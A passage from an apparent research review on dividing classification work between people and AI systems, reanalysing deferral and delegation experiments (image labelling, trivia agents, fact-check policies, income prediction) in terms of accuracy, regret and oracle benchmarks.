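| Model alone | 91.68% | 0% | 81.15% | 0% |
| Best expert alone | 98.95% | 100% | 80.58% | 100% |
| Conformal method | 99.22% | 49% | 89.58% | 39% |
| Strongest trained method | 99.62% | 100% | 89.15% | 15% |

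On both datasets, the conformal method beat the best expert while deferring fewer than half of the images. It won by 9 points on the skin images but by only 0.27 points on the photographs, where the main benefit was the time saved.

With all three classifiers, the trained methods deferred every CIFAR-10H photograph to a person. Their higher accuracy therefore reflects learning which person to ask rather than how to divide work between people and an AI.

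In the skin-image comparison, the conformal method was 0.43 points more accurate than the trained method but deferred 24 more images per 100, or about 56 extra human answers for each error avoided. The comparison can't separate better allocation from a better AI, because the trained method also continued to train its classifier, which raised the classifier's standalone accuracy by 3.8 to 4.9 points across the three models. Bary and colleagues give the accuracies of the model and the best expert but not how often the model and all the experts are wrong together, so the oracle's score is missing here too.

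The conformal method's clearest advantage is that it needs less data. It used 1,500 answers from each expert on CIFAR-10H, where the trained methods used 50,000. Bary and colleagues report that it needs up to 91.3% fewer answers than a trained method needs to match it, but that figure comes from a comparison with the version whose classifier started untrained. The same calculation for the version with a pretrained classifier gives about 87% fewer.

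### Simulated experts and sampled answers

Together, these four papers describe 19 sets of experiments, counting each dataset once per paper. In 12 of them, the "human" answers came from a simulation or a neural network rather than a person. Mozannar and Sontag simulated the expert in five of their six, Mozannar and colleagues in two of seven, and Bary and colleagues in one of two. Soen and colleagues used a neural network as the expert in all four of theirs. Konuk and colleagues' ultrasound study is unusual in having readings from 66 doctors.

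Simulated experts often have strengths that are easy for a system to recognise, which is seldom true of real doctors. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, the expert is always right on images from the first *k* of ten classes and guesses at random on the rest. If *k* = 5 and the errors of their classifier, which is 90.5% accurate alone, are spread evenly over the classes, a rule that sends images from the first five classes to the expert scores 95.2%, and the hindsight oracle scores 95.7%. Recognising which half of the classes an image belongs to would therefore capture 91% of the oracle's gain over the classifier alone.

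Simulated experts also tend not to struggle with the same images as the AI. The expert in that test is no worse on a blurred cat than on a clear one. The CIFAR-10H results suggest that real people do find the AI's difficult images harder. Under joint training, the annotators were 93.2% accurate on the deferred photographs, but the published figures imply that they would have been 97.1% accurate on those the AI kept. Deferral helps less when people struggle with the same images as the AI, so results with simulated experts probably overstate what it would achieve with real ones.

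No dataset of real answers can provide an expert's true error rates, but a simulation can, which lets researchers compare a trained system with a rule that uses those rates. Mozannar and Sontag did this for offensive tweets, with a simulated expert whose accuracy depended on the dialect. Joint training scored 92.9% and separate estimates 92.4%, both within a percentage point of the 93.2% scored by a rule that used the expert's true accuracy on each dialect.

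Drawing one real answer per item from a group of annotators causes a different problem, because the "human" is a different person on each photograph. Average accuracy is still reliable, with a standard deviation of only 0.18 points when Mozannar and Sontag redrew the CIFAR-10H answers 100 times. But while a system can learn that people recognise horses (97.8%) more reliably than cats (91.0%), it can't learn that one annotator is excellent at cats. Scores based on sampled answers may therefore understate how well a system could do with one person whose strengths it had learned.

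Bary and colleagues needed human answers for 50,000 training photographs that the annotators had never seen, so they generated the answers from records of how often people confused each pair of classes. In these generated answers, every photograph of a cat is equally difficult. The trained methods therefore could not learn which cat photographs people find hard, while the conformal method was unaffected because it uses only accuracy by class.

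A sampled answer can also inflate the human's score if it helped determine the label, as in Mozannar and colleagues' hate-speech data and all four chest X-ray tasks in their benchmark. Suppose three radiologists and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, and the label is the radiologists' majority verdict. Each radiologist would match the label 84% of the time, but the AI would match it only 74% of the time. The AI would appear to be 10 points less accurate than an equally accurate human, and sending it a random half of the X-rays would appear to lower the team's accuracy by 5 points.

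## People and a threshold rule allocating the same images

The experiments of Fügener and colleagues avoid most of these problems. Real people gave all the human answers, each person worked through a full set of images, and the correct labels came from an image database instead of the participants. People and a machine allocated the same images, so their allocations can be compared directly.

The final version of the work, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022), concludes that people delegated badly and did not benefit from delegating, because they could not judge their own abilities. The data support only part of that conclusion.

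### The task and the simulated rule

The researchers took 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet. For each photograph, participants chose among ten classes, such as breeds of dog, with 13 example pictures of each class on the screen. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, a neural network from 2016 that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They earned a fixed fee plus 5 cents for each correct answer, whether their own or the AI's.

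Study 1, run in August 2018, randomly assigned 449 workers to three groups. One group of 149 classified every image alone. Another 154 had the delegate button and knew the AI's overall accuracy. The remaining 146 supplied the human answers for the condition in which the AI delegates.

The researchers simulated that delegation afterwards by pairing each person with the AI. The pair got the AI's answer if the AI's score for its best answer was at least 0.717, and the person's answer otherwise. This threshold was the average accuracy of the people who worked alone, so the AI delegated an image to the person whenever its estimated chance of being right was below that average.

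### Regret in Study 1

The image counts for the four outcomes follow from the accuracies of people alone (71.7%), the AI alone (77.0%) and the hindsight oracle (89.9%). The counts aren't whole numbers because the human column is an average over many people.

| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 58.8 | 18.2 | 77.0 |
| **AI wrong** | 12.9 | 10.1 | 23.0 |
| **Total** | 71.7 | 28.3 | 100 |

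About 31 images in 100 were therefore decisive, and 18 of those favoured the AI.

| Allocation | Accuracy | Regret | Allocation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% | 18.2 points | 41% |
| People delegating to the AI | 74.0% | 15.9 points | 49% |
| AI alone | 77.0% | 12.9 points | 59% |
| AI delegating to people | 87.0% | 2.9 points | 91% |
| Hindsight oracle | 89.9% | 0 | 100% |

Versions of the work differ on whose answers produced the 89.9%. The first version, *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), attributes it to the AI paired with the 146 people in the simulated condition. The revised version attributes it in one place to the people who worked alone and in another to the 146. Both groups did the same task and were randomly assigned, so their average accuracies should be close. But they could easily differ by 2 or 3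 points, and the 18.2 in the table could be off by as much. The 12.9 depends only on the oracle and the AI, not on the people's average accuracy.

### Which images the AI passed on

Fügener and colleagues report that the AI was right on 98.6% of the images it kept. With 100 images in total, that percentage is possible only if it kept between 69 and 74 of them and got exactly one wrong. Every pair gets credit for the AI's right answers on those images, and the worst pair scored 71, so the AI kept at most 72.

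The AI therefore delegated 28 to 31 images to people, including 22 of the 23 it would have got wrong. People also found these images hard, but they were right on 57% to 61% of them, whereas the AI would have been right on 21% to 29%. Delegating them added 10 right answers, or about one for every three human answers.

At that coverage, random allocation would score about 75.4%, so the rule closed roughly 80% of the gap between random allocation and the oracle.

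It also made the choice of person matter less. People working alone scored from 31% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 13.2 points. For the pairs, the standard deviation was 4.2 points, and only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. People in the pairs answered fewer than a third of the images, which limited how much their mistakes could lower the pair's score.

### Teaching people the rule

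Study 2 asked why people delegated so much less effectively. Perhaps they didn't know a good rule, or were unwilling to hand work to a machine, or couldn't tell which images they would get wrong. The researchers had 453 new participants rate their certainty about each image from 1 to 4 and divided them into three groups:

- The first group could delegate freely, as in Study 1.
- The second could also delegate freely, but received advice to delegate any image they rated 1, 2 or 3 and to answer those they rated 4.
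- The third had no button. Any image they rated below 4 went to the AI automatically.

The table places the three groups on a team accuracy curve, with the AI's rule from Study 1 for comparison.

| Condition | Coverage | Accuracy | Random allocation | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to delegate | 13.1% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 84.8% | 19% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% | 73.5% | 89.9% | 20% |
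| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% | 73.5% | 89.9% | 24% |
| AI's rule (Study 1) | 69–72% | 87.0% | about 75.4% | 89.9% | about 80% |

Explaining the rule more than doubled delegation but hardly changed how well people chose which images to delegate. The 1.9-point gain in accuracy from explaining it was not statistically significant. Enforcing the rule raised accuracy by 2.7 points over free delegation (p = 0.048). About 1.1 of those points would have come from delegating 20 more images at random, since the AI was more accurate than people on average. Neither group did significantly better or worse than the AI alone.

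The shares for people are approximate. Nobody in Study 2 worked without the AI, so the random and oracle columns use the solo accuracy from Study 1. If the Study 2 participants, working alone, would have scored one point higher than those in Study 1, the first share would fall from 19% to 12%.

Delegation rates also varied widely between people. In the free group the average was 13.1% but the median was 8%, and one person delegated 68% of the images. Someone who delegates nothing can't gain from the AI however good their judgement is, so the average of the individual oracle scores is lower than the 84.8% in the table. This would make the 19% too low. (A related experiment, *Exploring User Heterogeneity in Human Delegation Behavior towards AI* (Fuegener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021), sorts people into four types of delegator.)

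### Did people know what they did not know?

Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked metaknowledge, the ability to judge what they know. Their main evidence comes from splitting the images into 41 harder ones, which fewer than 70% of people working alone got right, and 59 easier ones, which at least 70% got right. Among the easier images, people delegated more as difficulty increased. Among the harder images, neither delegation nor certainty had a detectable relation to difficulty. Teaching or enforcing the rule didn't change this.

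The researchers call delegation of the hard images random, but this is true only within that group. Their fitted lines and the overall averages imply that people working alone got about 48% of the hard images right and 88% of the easy ones. In Study 1, people delegated roughly 18% of the hard images and 9% of the easy ones. In Study 2, after hearing the rule, people delegated about 54% of the hard images and 21% of the easy ones. So people could tell hard images from easy ones, though far from perfectly.

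A flat line among the hard images can also be reasonable. Suppose a participant knows only that the AI is right 77% of the time. They should delegate an image that people get right 30% of the time, and also one that people get right 60% of the time. A participant who reasoned this way would delegate all the hard images, and the line would be flat at 100%. In Study 1 the line was flat at 18%, and that low rate is a more obvious problem than the flatness.

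If people knew exactly when they were right, delegation would fall steadily as accuracy rose. For example, if 60% of people recognised a particular breed of dog, the other 40% would delegate it. Delegation showed no such decline, so people didn't always know when they were right. But averages for each image can't show how well any one person judged their own answers, because they combine people who recognised the breed with people who didn't.

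The certainty ratings are a more direct test. In the free group, people's accuracy on the images they kept rose with each step of the scale:

| Certainty | Accuracy on images they kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 87% |

People therefore knew a good deal about which answers were likely to be wrong. This makes the small gain from the enforced rule puzzling, because the rule sent the AI exactly those images on which people's accuracy was below the AI's 77%.

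The likely explanation is that the AI was also worse on those images. In the enforced group, people answered 66.5% of the images themselves. If they were right on 87% of them, as in the free group, they gave 57.9 of the 77.5 right answers per 100 images. The AI then gave the other 19.6 on its 33.5 images, an accuracy of 59%. If people were right on only 82%, perhaps because some overstated their certainty, the AI's accuracy on its share was 69%. For the AI to have reached 77%, people must have been right on only 78% of the answers they called certain.

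Study 1 supports the same conclusion. People were right on 74.9% of the images they kept, and they delegated about an eighth of the images, which implies that the AI was right on roughly two-thirds of the delegated ones.

Sending the AI the images that people rated 3 for certainty may therefore have gained little. People were right on 68% of the ones they kept, and the AI was probably not much better on such images. The AI was also right on most of the images people felt sure of, so keeping those gained little over using the AI for everything. Much of the 12.4-point regret that remained under the enforced rule may have been unavoidable for someone who knew only their own certainty and the AI's average accuracy.

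Poor self-knowledge is still part of the explanation, because a person who always knew whether they were right could match the oracle without knowing anything about the AI. But people also lacked information about which images the AI would get wrong.

### Reluctance to delegate

Fügener and colleagues reject the explanation that people were unwilling to use the AI, because people delegated far more once they knew the rule, and because in every group they delegated the images they felt least sure of. The second point shows that people were consistent, but not that they delegated enough. In the free group, the average certainty was about 3.2 out of 4. An average that low requires at least 26% of the ratings to be below 4, even if all of those were 1s. People delegated only 13% of the images, so they kept at least half of the images they were not fully certain about.

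Overconfidence, rather than dislike of the machine, could explain this. In the 2019 version, people overestimated how many images they had classified correctly by an average of 8%. Someone who scores 74 but expects to score 80 has an apparent reason not to delegate to an AI that scores 77.

This explanation fits the enforced group less well. Its certainty ratings on hard images averaged about 3.2, compared with 2.8 in the free group. The researchers suggest that some participants may have reported a 4 to keep the image from going to the AI, which would be a form of reluctance.

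### Feedback

Feedback that could have helped people learn to delegate better made no significant difference in Study 3. After every image, 141 participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one, while about 148 others saw none of these. Accuracy was 54.4% with feedback and 53.4% without it, and the delegation rates were 12.4% and 12.0%.

This is weak evidence that feedback doesn't work, because the results are consistent with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 6. The study took place in February 2021, and the researchers attribute the low scores to careless work during the pandemic. At least half the participants in each group delegated no more than one image in 100, although delegating everything would have raised the average score by more than 20 points. People clicking through the images quickly may not have read the feedback.

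The 2019 version contains a better feedback experiment, with 604 participants. Half of them learned whether they had been right on each of the first 50 images. Half could then delegate on the second 50. Feedback again had almost no effect on accuracy or on the amount of delegation.

However, the delegate button raised accuracy from 71.1% to 76.5% when people received no feedback, a clearly significant difference. These people delegated 19% of the images to the AI. Unlike Study 2, this comparison had its own group of people working alone. If the oracle's accuracy on these 50 images was close to 89.9%, people closed about a quarter of the gap between random allocation and the oracle.

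The published conclusion that people did not benefit from delegating is therefore too strong. In Study 1 they gained 2.4 points over people working alone. This gain wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12), but the data don't rule out a gain of up to 5 points. People did not beat the AI by a significant margin in any of the experiments.

### Blurred images

An AI's confidence scores may be less reliable on images unlike those it trained on. Study 4 tested this in January 2021 by repeating the task with the same kind of photographs at a lower resolution. The AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%. People alone scored 48.1%, but careless work may again explain much of their drop, since the participants in Study 3 did little better on sharp images.

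People with a delegate button scored 51.2%. They delegated only 7.6% of the images, so random delegation would have added less than half a point. Taken at face value, the 3.1-point gain means that delegating an image made it about 41 percentage points more likely to be answered correctly. That gain per image is larger than with the AI's rule in Study 1, but some of it is probably due to a chance difference between the two groups (p = 0.093).

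The researchers then simulated the AI's rule at every threshold from 0 to 1, using the answers of the 150 people who worked alone:

| Threshold | Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI answers everything | 54% |
| 0.50 | AI answers if its score is at least 0.50 | about 63% |
| 1 | People answer everything | 48.1% |

Every threshold between 0 and 0.95 beat both the AI and people working alone. The best threshold scored 9 points above the AI, almost the same gain as with sharp images. This gain is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the same answers they scored. But the best threshold was close to the average human accuracy of 48.1%, so setting it to that average in advance would have lost little of the gain.

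The sweep is a team accuracy curve with the threshold on the horizontal axis instead of coverage. Fügener and colleagues don't report how many images the AI kept at each threshold or how often it and a person were both wrong. The regret and the share of the gap closed are therefore unknown for the blurred images.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The AI's rule used the average accuracy of 149 people on the same 100 images it was about to allocate. An organisation that hadn't yet tested its staff wouldn't have this number. But the participants with a delegate button also knew the AI's average accuracy, so they and the AI could each compare their confidence in an image with the other's average. The exact threshold also mattered little, since any value between 0.65 and 0.81 would have given an accuracy above 84% in Study 1.

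The AI's main advantage was the quality of its confidence scores. On the sharp images, its average score was 0.769, close to its accuracy of 77 out of 100. A threshold on those scores caught 22 of its 23 errors. If people would have made about 28 errors each working alone, the enforced rule in Study 2 probably caught between 57% and 70% of them. The AI had learned its scores from a huge number of labelled photographs of the same kind, whereas most participants had no record of their own mistakes. The rule still worked on the blurred images, where the AI had less of this advantage.

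People could have been given more information than an average. In *Enhancing AI Use*, a later delegation experiment, people delegated more effectively when they saw both the AI's certainty before choosing and its result afterwards, but neither helped on its own.

People also chose among ten options, while the AI chose among all 1,000 classes. The correct class was among the AI's top five answers for 94 of the 100 images, including 17 of the 23 it got wrong. On some of these 17, the AI's wrong first choice may not have been one of the ten options that people saw. Limiting the AI to the same ten options would then have corrected its answer without any human help. The difference in options may therefore have inflated the number of images that only people got right (12.9 in 100), and so the 10 points that the AI gained by delegating. It doesn't affect the comparison between the two ways of delegating,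 since both used the same AI answers.

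## Later tests of human and machine allocation

Fügener and colleagues compared human and machine allocation only on photographs of objects and animals. Later experiments had people and AI systems divide trivia questions, fact-checks and income predictions between them. Some experiments also gave the human delegators more information, such as a record of the AI's mistakes or charts of where it tends to be right.

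### Muting an AI in a trivia tournament

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments of quizbowl, a team trivia game. A moderator reads a question whose clues get steadily easier, and any player can buzz to interrupt and answer. A right answer earns 10 points, while a wrong answer before the question ends loses 5 points and bars the player's whole team from that question. The 23 experienced human players formed nine teams, and each team picked two AI agents to play alongside it. The 16 agents used language models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

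An agent could buzz on its own. Teams could mute an agent before a game or between questions, and a muted agent couldn't buzz for the rest of that game. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the question had mentioned only that a work featured a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent immediately.

Leaving an agent unmuted is a loose form of delegation, because the people on the team can still buzz first. In the tournaments, a human answered 17.9% of the questions before any AI buzzed. People were also more careful, and 20.0% of their buzzes were wrong, compared with 29.4% of the AIs'.

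A team could mute an agent at 20 moments in a game. To score these decisions, Gor and colleagues estimated how many points the team would have earned each time with the agent muted and with it active. Their oracle is the muting strategy that earns the most points, given full knowledge of the questions and of what the agents would do. A team's share is its gain over a team that never mutes anyone, divided by the oracle's gain over the same baseline.

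Eight of the nine teams earned more points per game with muting than without it, and those eight captured 79% of the oracle's gain. The ninth, a strong team, muted so readily that it lost points its agents would have won. Its share of that gain was therefore zero or negative, so the figure for all nine teams would be lower than 79%.

The timing of the mutings looks much worse than the 79%. Only 9% came at the best moment, 73% came too late, and the 18% that came too early were early by an average of 9.8 questions. An invented game of ten questions shows how a team can time its muting badly and still capture most of the gain:

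| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Points from leaving the agent on** | +10 | −5 | −5 | −5 | +10 | −5 | −5 | +10 | −5 | −5 |
| **Total if muted after this question** | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

If the team never mutes the agent, the agent lowers the team's score by 5 points. Muting it after question 1 is best and leaves the team 10 points up, a gain of 15 over never muting. A team that waits until after question 5 is four questions late but still ends 5 points up, which captures 10 of the possible 15 points, or 67%. Late muting is hard to avoid because a team that learns about an agent by watching it fail will always act later than an oracle with advance knowledge of the failures.

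The never-mute baseline makes the 79% easier to reach. Whenever an agent loses points over a whole game, this baseline gives a team credit for a decision that needs little skill. In the invented game, a team that muted the agent before question 1 would score 0 and capture 33% of the gain without judging when to mute. The team that mutes after question 5 captures 5 of 10 points, or 50%, when the baseline is instead the better of the two fixed arrangements, which here is muting from the start.

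Muting an agent for the rest of a game is also a coarser decision than allocating each item. An oracle that could switch the agent on and off would use it for questions 1, 5 and 8 and end 30 points up. Against that oracle, the same team captures 10 of 35 points, or 29%. The oracle used by Gor and colleagues is easier to match because it loses all of an agent's later right answers when it mutes that agent. The human's task is easier too, because a team can see the agent's record and only has to judge whether the agent is worth keeping from then on. The participants in the study by Fügener and colleagues had to judge whether they or the AI would be right about one particular photograph.

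An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. Teams muted agents up to 30% more often on topics where the AIs struggled, such as music and spatial reasoning, and left them on for literature and military history. Teams also learned which agents to pick. At the in-person event, the order in which teams picked the eight agents had a correlation of 0.76 with the points those agents earned. The correlation at the online event was 0.57, which is not statistically significant with eight agents.

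The estimates behind the 79% have two weak points. When an agent buzzed early and got the answer wrong, nobody can know whether a teammate would have answered correctly later. The calculation also leaves out the bonus that a team wins with each right answer, a three-part question worth up to 30 points. Including it would make an agent's right answers worth more, but it would also increase the points lost when an agent spoiled a question for its teammates, so the best moment to mute could be earlier or later.

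### Choosing after seeing the answers

On the bonus questions, by contrast, the team first agreed on an answer to each part without help, then saw both agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer. This is advice rather than delegation, but a hindsight oracle can still choose among the team's first answer and the two agents' answers.

| Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
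| People's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Whichever agent is right, if either is | 77.6% |
| Hindsight oracle over people and agents | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams matched the oracle, but none of the clinicians that Campagner and colleagues studied did. Trivia probably suits this kind of choice, because a player who couldn't recall an answer will often recognise it when someone else says it. The teams' half-point lead over the oracle could be real, since they sometimes reached a right answer that nobody had proposed. It could also come from the grading, because a program judged the agents' answers, while human judges checked correctness elsewhere.

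The quizbowl teams improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, the teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. Feedback barely helped Fügener and colleagues' online workers, but the quizbowl players were competing in a game they love and could discuss the choice.

### A rule for automating fact-checks

No machine decided when to mute an agent in the tournaments, so they can't show whether a machine would have done better. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested machine allocation with human participants, who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false and could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities against known answers.

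If the AI gives a statement a probability $x$ of being true, its best guess is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. Let $V(x)$ be the chance that a person who sees $x$ classifies the statement correctly. The best policy then gives the statement to a person when

$$V(x) > \max(x,\, 1-x)$$

and otherwise lets the AI decide. This is the best attainable rule for a chooser who knows only the AI's probability, with one complication. A person's accuracy now depends on what the policy tells them.

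Agarwal and colleagues estimated $V$ from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability. When that probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI could only have guessed. When the AI was confident, people did worse than the AI because they overruled it too often. The two curves cross at AI probabilities of 33% and 69%. The best policy therefore automates all statements outside that range and sends the rest, about 45% of the total, to people.

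To predict how other policies would perform, the researchers assumed that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told. For example, if people see no AI prediction for individual statements and know only that 57% of the statements sent to them are true, their predicted accuracy is $V(0.57)$, or 64%. Under this assumption, one experiment is enough to predict the accuracy of any policy that automates some statements and reveals some or all of the AI's information about the others.

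They then tested five policies on about 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy. The AI alone would score 73.3%.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything, without AI predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
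| AI decides when confident; people judge the rest without its predictions | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people judge the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The largest error was for people working without AI predictions, who did better than expected. This is probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also easier for people, so accuracy doesn't depend only on the probability people are told.

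The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and beat people who had the AI's probability for every statement by 2.6 points. It also took less human time, averaging 20 seconds per statement across all statements instead of 45.

Under that policy, people still see AI predictions for the statements they judge, so it mixes delegation with advice. The policy that hides those predictions is much closer to pure delegation, and it scored only 0.2 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Almost all of the gain therefore came from dividing the statements well. The AI's advice added little on the statements people judged because the AI's confidence was low on those.

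Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical classifier as a benchmark, combining the AI's probability with the probability each participant reported. It scored 75.3%, which was 2.0 percentage points above the AI alone. The best policy gained 1.6 of those points, or 80%, and the policy that hides the predictions gained 70%.

A hindsight oracle would be far harder to match because it also gets credit for lucky guesses. If unaided people's errors were independent of the AI's, both would be wrong on about 8% of statements, so the oracle would score 92%. The policy that hides the predictions would then close about 8% of the gap instead of 70%.

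The experiment may also help explain why people with the final say did worse than the AI. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true. In the researchers' model of how people combined their own information with the AI's, removing overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while giving the AI's information its proper weight would add only 0.1 points. This fits Fügener and colleagues' explanation that people delegate poorly because they misjudge themselves, rather than because they distrust the machine.

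### Telling delegators more about the task and the AI

If people delegate badly because they misjudge whether they or the AI is more likely to be right, better information might help. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 240 people, who judged whether US residents earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw each resident's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and could answer themselves or delegate to the AI, a decision tree that was 77% accurate in separate tests.

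The researchers divided the participants into four equal groups. One group saw charts of how income varies with each attribute, such as the share of high earners in each occupation. Another saw charts of how the AI's accuracy varies with each attribute. A third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Each participant made 12 delegation decisions and then classified all 12 residents, including those they had delegated.

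| Charts shown | Change in cases delegated, out of 12 | Change in team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Income by attribute | −0.85 | +1.7 points |
| AI accuracy by attribute | +0.97 | +2.5 points |
| Both | +0.68 | +7.2 points |

The changes are relative to the control group, and only the 7.2-point gain in accuracy is statistically significant. Delegation rose among people who saw only the AI's accuracy and fell among people who saw only the income charts, and the difference of 1.8 cases between the two groups is significant. Neither group was significantly more accurate than the control group, so the charts could change how much people delegated without making them much more accurate.

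More delegation explains little of the 7.2-point gain. In a pilot, people were right on about 57% of cases, roughly 20 points below the AI, so delegating another 0.68 of 12 cases at random would add about 1 point. Spitzer and colleagues credit the rest to better choices about which cases to delegate. But studying charts of income by occupation may also have made people better at predicting incomes, which would raise team accuracy on the cases they kept. Team accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, but participants' own answers to all 12 cases could. Even with both kinds of chart, the teams did not beat the better of the human and the AI working alone.

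Spitzer and Holstein (2026) study the beliefs behind such choices in *Believing vs. Achieving*. The paper is almost certainly a new analysis of the earlier experiment's data, not a replication, because the number of participants, their ages, the gender split and the completion time all match exactly. Participants rated their own and the AI's general ability before starting, then rated both again for each case.

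People's ratings of themselves on individual cases averaged about the same as their general self-rating, but they rated the AI higher on individual cases than in general. In the control group, this gap was about 10 percentage points, although people had seen none of the AI's answers. Showing people only charts of the AI's accuracy cut the gap to 3 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The group shown both kinds of chart still had a gap of 8.5 points but had the best team accuracy, so correcting this optimism can't explain the improvement.

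Spitzer and Holstein then tested how these shifts in belief relate to delegation and accuracy. When people felt more capable on a case than in general, they were much less likely to delegate it, with a coefficient of −3.07 on the log-odds scale. The team was also less likely to get the case right, though the coefficient was only −0.36. People were more likely to delegate a case when they felt the AI was especially suited to it, but this feeling had no significant effect on accuracy. The charts strengthened several of the links between belief and delegation but none between belief and accuracy.

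The researchers interpret this as a disconnect between what drives people's choices and what helps the team. The disconnect is partly arithmetic, because delegation can change the result only in decisive cases. Anything that affects accuracy through delegation will therefore affect accuracy much less than it affects delegation. The negative coefficient for accuracy is also unsurprising when the AI is about 20 points more accurate than the people, since keeping a case usually means leaving it to the less accurate party.

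The new analysis also makes the benefit of showing both kinds of chart less certain. Its model allows for differences between participants and between cases, and the estimated gain for the group shown both is about 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to +9.

Explanations of an AI's reasoning could also help delegators. Spitzer and Holstein cite a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues of how explanations affect people's confidence in their own judgement and their decisions to delegate. According to Spitzer and Holstein, explanations meant to make people's confidence more accurate can distort it in new ways and lead to worse decisions. Spitzer and Holstein give no separate figures for delegation and accuracy.

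### The machine's advantage beyond images

The table lists these results alongside those of Fügener and colleagues. The percentages have different starting points and benchmarks, so they can be compared only within a study.

| Study and task | Who chose | What each choice covered | Gap measured | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fügener and colleagues, images | People | One image | AI alone to hindsight oracle | −23% (−3.0 of 12.9 points) |
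| Fügener and colleagues, images | Threshold on the AI's confidence | One image | AI alone to hindsight oracle | 78% (10.0 of 12.9 points) |
| Gor and colleagues, trivia muting | People | The rest of a game | No muting to best muting in hindsight | 79%, for eight of nine teams |
| Gor and colleagues, trivia bonuses | People who had seen the AIs' answers | One part of a question | Random AI to hindsight oracle | 102% (22.3 of 21.8 points) |
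| Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checks | People who had seen the AI's probability | One statement | AI alone to statistical classifier | −50% (−1.0 of 2.0 points) |
| Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checks | Rule based on the AI's probability | One statement | AI alone to statistical classifier | 80% (1.6 of 2.0 points) |
| Spitzer and colleagues, incomes | People | One case | None reported | Cannot be computed from the group differences |

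Fact-checking is the only new task in which both people and a machine rule made the choices. As in the image study, people with the final say did worse than the AI alone, and the rule did better. But the rule's lead over people was 2.6 points on fact-checks, compared with 13 on images. There was less room for improvement, since even the statistical classifier beat GPT-4o by only 2 points. The comparison was also more favorable to people, because they saw the AI's probability for every statement before deciding, while Fügener and colleagues' participants knew only its average accuracy.

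The trivia results suggest that a similar rule could fail elsewhere. The agents' confidence scores came from different systems and had not been calibrated against one another. When the people and the agents disagreed, choosing the answer by the agents' stated confidence did little better than chance. Gor and colleagues also looked at the teams' revised answers in cases where the agents disagreed and at least one available answer was right. Teams that went by confidence scores were right on 6 of 11, while those that went by their own knowledge of the subject were right on 210 of 231. The two successful machine rules relied on much better scores. GPT-4o's probabilities had been calibrated on the same collection of statements it later judged, and the image classifier's average confidence nearly equaled its accuracy.

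The August 2026 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* also estimates what would happen with a current language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With web access, Sol correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The researchers combined Sol's probabilities with the $V$ they had measured in 2024, so the estimates are predictions rather than results from a new test on people.

| | AI alone | People judge everything and see the AI's probability | Best policy | Share sent to people under the best policy |
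|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol with web access** | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

The best policy would still send about one statement in seven to people, but they would add less than half a point because Sol's confidence is rarely as low as GPT-4o's was. Giving people the final say on every statement would do 3.4 points worse than using Sol alone, assuming they overrule Sol as readily as they overruled GPT-4o. The predicted lead of machine allocation over human discretion therefore grows from 1.6 points with GPT-4o to 3.7 with Sol, even though people have less to add.

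## Sampling error, wrong labels and behaviour that changes in use

Many of the differences reported so far are only 2 or 3 points, so they could disappear with another sample of items or a few corrected labels. Most of the curves also use answers that people gave before an AI started passing them work, and people may answer differently afterwards.

### The standard error of regret

In the running example, the policy that sends 20 images to the human has a regret of 6 points. Another 100 images of the same kind would give a somewhat different figure. Regret is a proportion, the share of all items that are decisive and misallocated, so its standard error (the typical size of this chance variation) is

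$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times 0.94}{100}} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 12 points. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 2,300 images.

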